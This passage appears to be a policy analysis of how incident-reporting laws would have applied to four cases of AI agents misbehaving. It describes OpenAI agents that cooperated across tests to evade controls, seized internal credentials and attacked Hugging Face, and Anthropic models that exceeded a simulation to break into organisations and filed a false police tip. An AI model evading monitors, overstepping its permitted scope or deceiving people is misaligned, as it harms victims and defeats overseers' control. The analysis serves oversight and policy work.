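| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 29 days to the agency, 38 to national cyber officials |
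| Three organisations | 85 to 114 days | 3 days for two of them; more than 3 for the third | No date given; public after 6 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 9 days to the police, 10 or 11 to the White House |

Victims waited 9, 83, 88 to 117, and 81 days to hear from the developer, a total of 261 to 290 days. Only 41 of those days came after the developer knew about the incidents.

Earlier notice would not have undone any of these events, but it would have helped the victims close the hole, check what else had come through it and correct their records. The Hugging Face incident is the exception, because OpenAI had signs of trouble before anything happened to the victim.

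### Who would have had to report

This test assumes that CIRCIA was in force as CISA proposed it, that NIS2 or a similar rule applied in each country, and that every victim was large enough to be covered. These assumptions are generous, partly because neither law applies to an Australian agency. The test also assumes that each organisation's reporting period began when it announced, confirmed or heard about the incident. Where two dates appear below, the first is NIS2's 24-hour deadline and the second is CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline.

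| Case | Cyber rules | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 17 or 19 July at the latest | Arguably nobody | OpenAI, by 25 July, at least for the model already on sale |
| Medicare portal | Services Australia, by 16 or 18 September | Nobody | OpenAI, by 17 August, if the code covers an internal agent |
| Three organisations | The two that heard, by 28 or 30 July | Nobody | Anthropic, by 29 July, for any model already on sale |
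| Philadelphia tip | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The cyber column is the weakest. Services Australia could argue that a few files without personal data were not a "substantial" loss. The Philadelphia police found no sign of unauthorised access, so there was no cyber incident.

Even where the cyber rules apply, they would have achieved little. Hugging Face had already disclosed its incident publicly by its deadline. Services Australia would have informed national officials one to three days sooner, at the end of a 92-day wait. Two of Anthropic's victims would have had to report to CISA by 30 July, the day Anthropic published its own report. The third could not have reported because nobody had yet managed to tell it about the incident.

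CIRCIA and NIS2 require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. This makes sense for an ordinary break-in, where the only other party who knows the facts is the attacker. In these four cases, the other party was an identifiable company with detailed logs and a legal department. In three of them, the victims knew nothing until the developer told them, or still did not know because the developer could not reach them. In the fourth, Hugging Face knew about the attack but needed OpenAI's evidence to confirm its source.

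A cyber rule might still apply to a developer that was also a victim. OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's own systems on 26 June and obtained internal passwords and keys on 19 July. If CIRCIA covered OpenAI and the second episode counted as a substantial incident, the company would have had to report it to CISA by about 22 July and name its own agents as responsible. But that report would have concerned the damage to OpenAI, with Hugging Face as background.

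The AI rules put the duty to report on the right party, but they set the threshold too high or leave it unclear whether they cover the relevant models. Nobody died or was injured in any of the four cases, so the only part of California's law that could apply is its clause on deceiving the developer, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it covers even the Hugging Face incident. The EU's code comes closest. Under it, the Medicare report would still have gone to Brussels 24 days before anyone in Australia heard, and the developer would have had no duty to tell Canberra.

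US officials tried to fill this gap with an announcement. On 9 October, the administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times. If that requirement had been a law with a 72-hour limit, Anthropic would have had to notify the Philadelphia police by 1 October.

The October 2026 practices would cover more of these events, but they are voluntary and came out after all four. They might also miss the break-ins by Anthropic's models, because a lawyer could argue that the models were following instructions, which told them to attack a target and set no limits on where to look. The better reading is that Anthropic had limited the exercise to a simulation and the models went beyond it.

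### What a deadline could have changed

If every developer had told its victims within 72 hours of detecting an incident, the victims' combined delays would have been 32 days shorter. Services Australia accounts for 26 of those days and the Philadelphia police for the other six. A 24-hour deadline would have saved six more days, so in these cases having a duty at all matters far more than whether the deadline is 24 or 72 hours.

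If each developer had instead found each incident within a week, the total saving would have been between 192 and 221 days, at least six times the saving from the 72-hour deadline. No reporting deadline could have produced this saving, because the clock would not have started until the developer found the incident.

The incidents could have been found sooner. Anthropic's July search took about a day to find three break-ins that had sat in its records for up to four months. The false tip took much longer to find, 67 days from the start of Anthropic's review, probably because a submitted form looks like ordinary work in a log, while an attack on a company looks wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company has since built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour automatically. These tools will work best on behaviour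 that somebody has already described.

Developers can learn from one another what to look for. Anthropic started searching two days after OpenAI's announcement and says the announcement prompted the search. This is a single case, and the Hugging Face attack was so prominent that any competitor would have checked. Still, it is a rare example of one AI developer's warning leading another to act within days, and three organisations that had noticed nothing stood to benefit.

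The delay at OpenAI had a different cause. Its alarms worked on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated them. They fixed the flaw that the agents had used and restarted the tests, but the agents found another. A rule requiring developers to report control incidents within 72 hours, even when no outsider was affected, would have made a report due by 8 July. That was three days before the attack, which would have given an agency little time to read the report, understand it and object.

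Such a rule might have helped indirectly. To describe the incident, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down that agents in separate tests were cooperating to get around its controls. That description might have reached the leaders who missed the significance of the notes, and it would have been even more useful before the tests resumed on 7 July. Hoefer notes that the October practices call for stronger controls before a system resumes operation, but OpenAI did strengthen its controls, by fixing the software without addressing the agents' behaviour.

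OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, and an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI seems to accept this, as it is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test, and building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

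A company might also have reasons to wait that it would not give in public. OpenAI's outside investigators, including the security company CrowdStrike, were working for its lawyers. The Pulse of NH reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI says the case has no merit. A deadline would at least give a developer's security staff an argument against lawyers who wanted more time.

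The larger gain would have to come from a duty to search, since a developer that never reads its logs has nothing to report. A law could require developers to check the records of agents with internet access every week. The checks could include tests that are supposed to run offline, since Anthropic's April incident began in one. The external auditors that six companies have promised to hire could confirm that the searches took place. They could also plant a few fake incidents in the logs and count how many the developer found.
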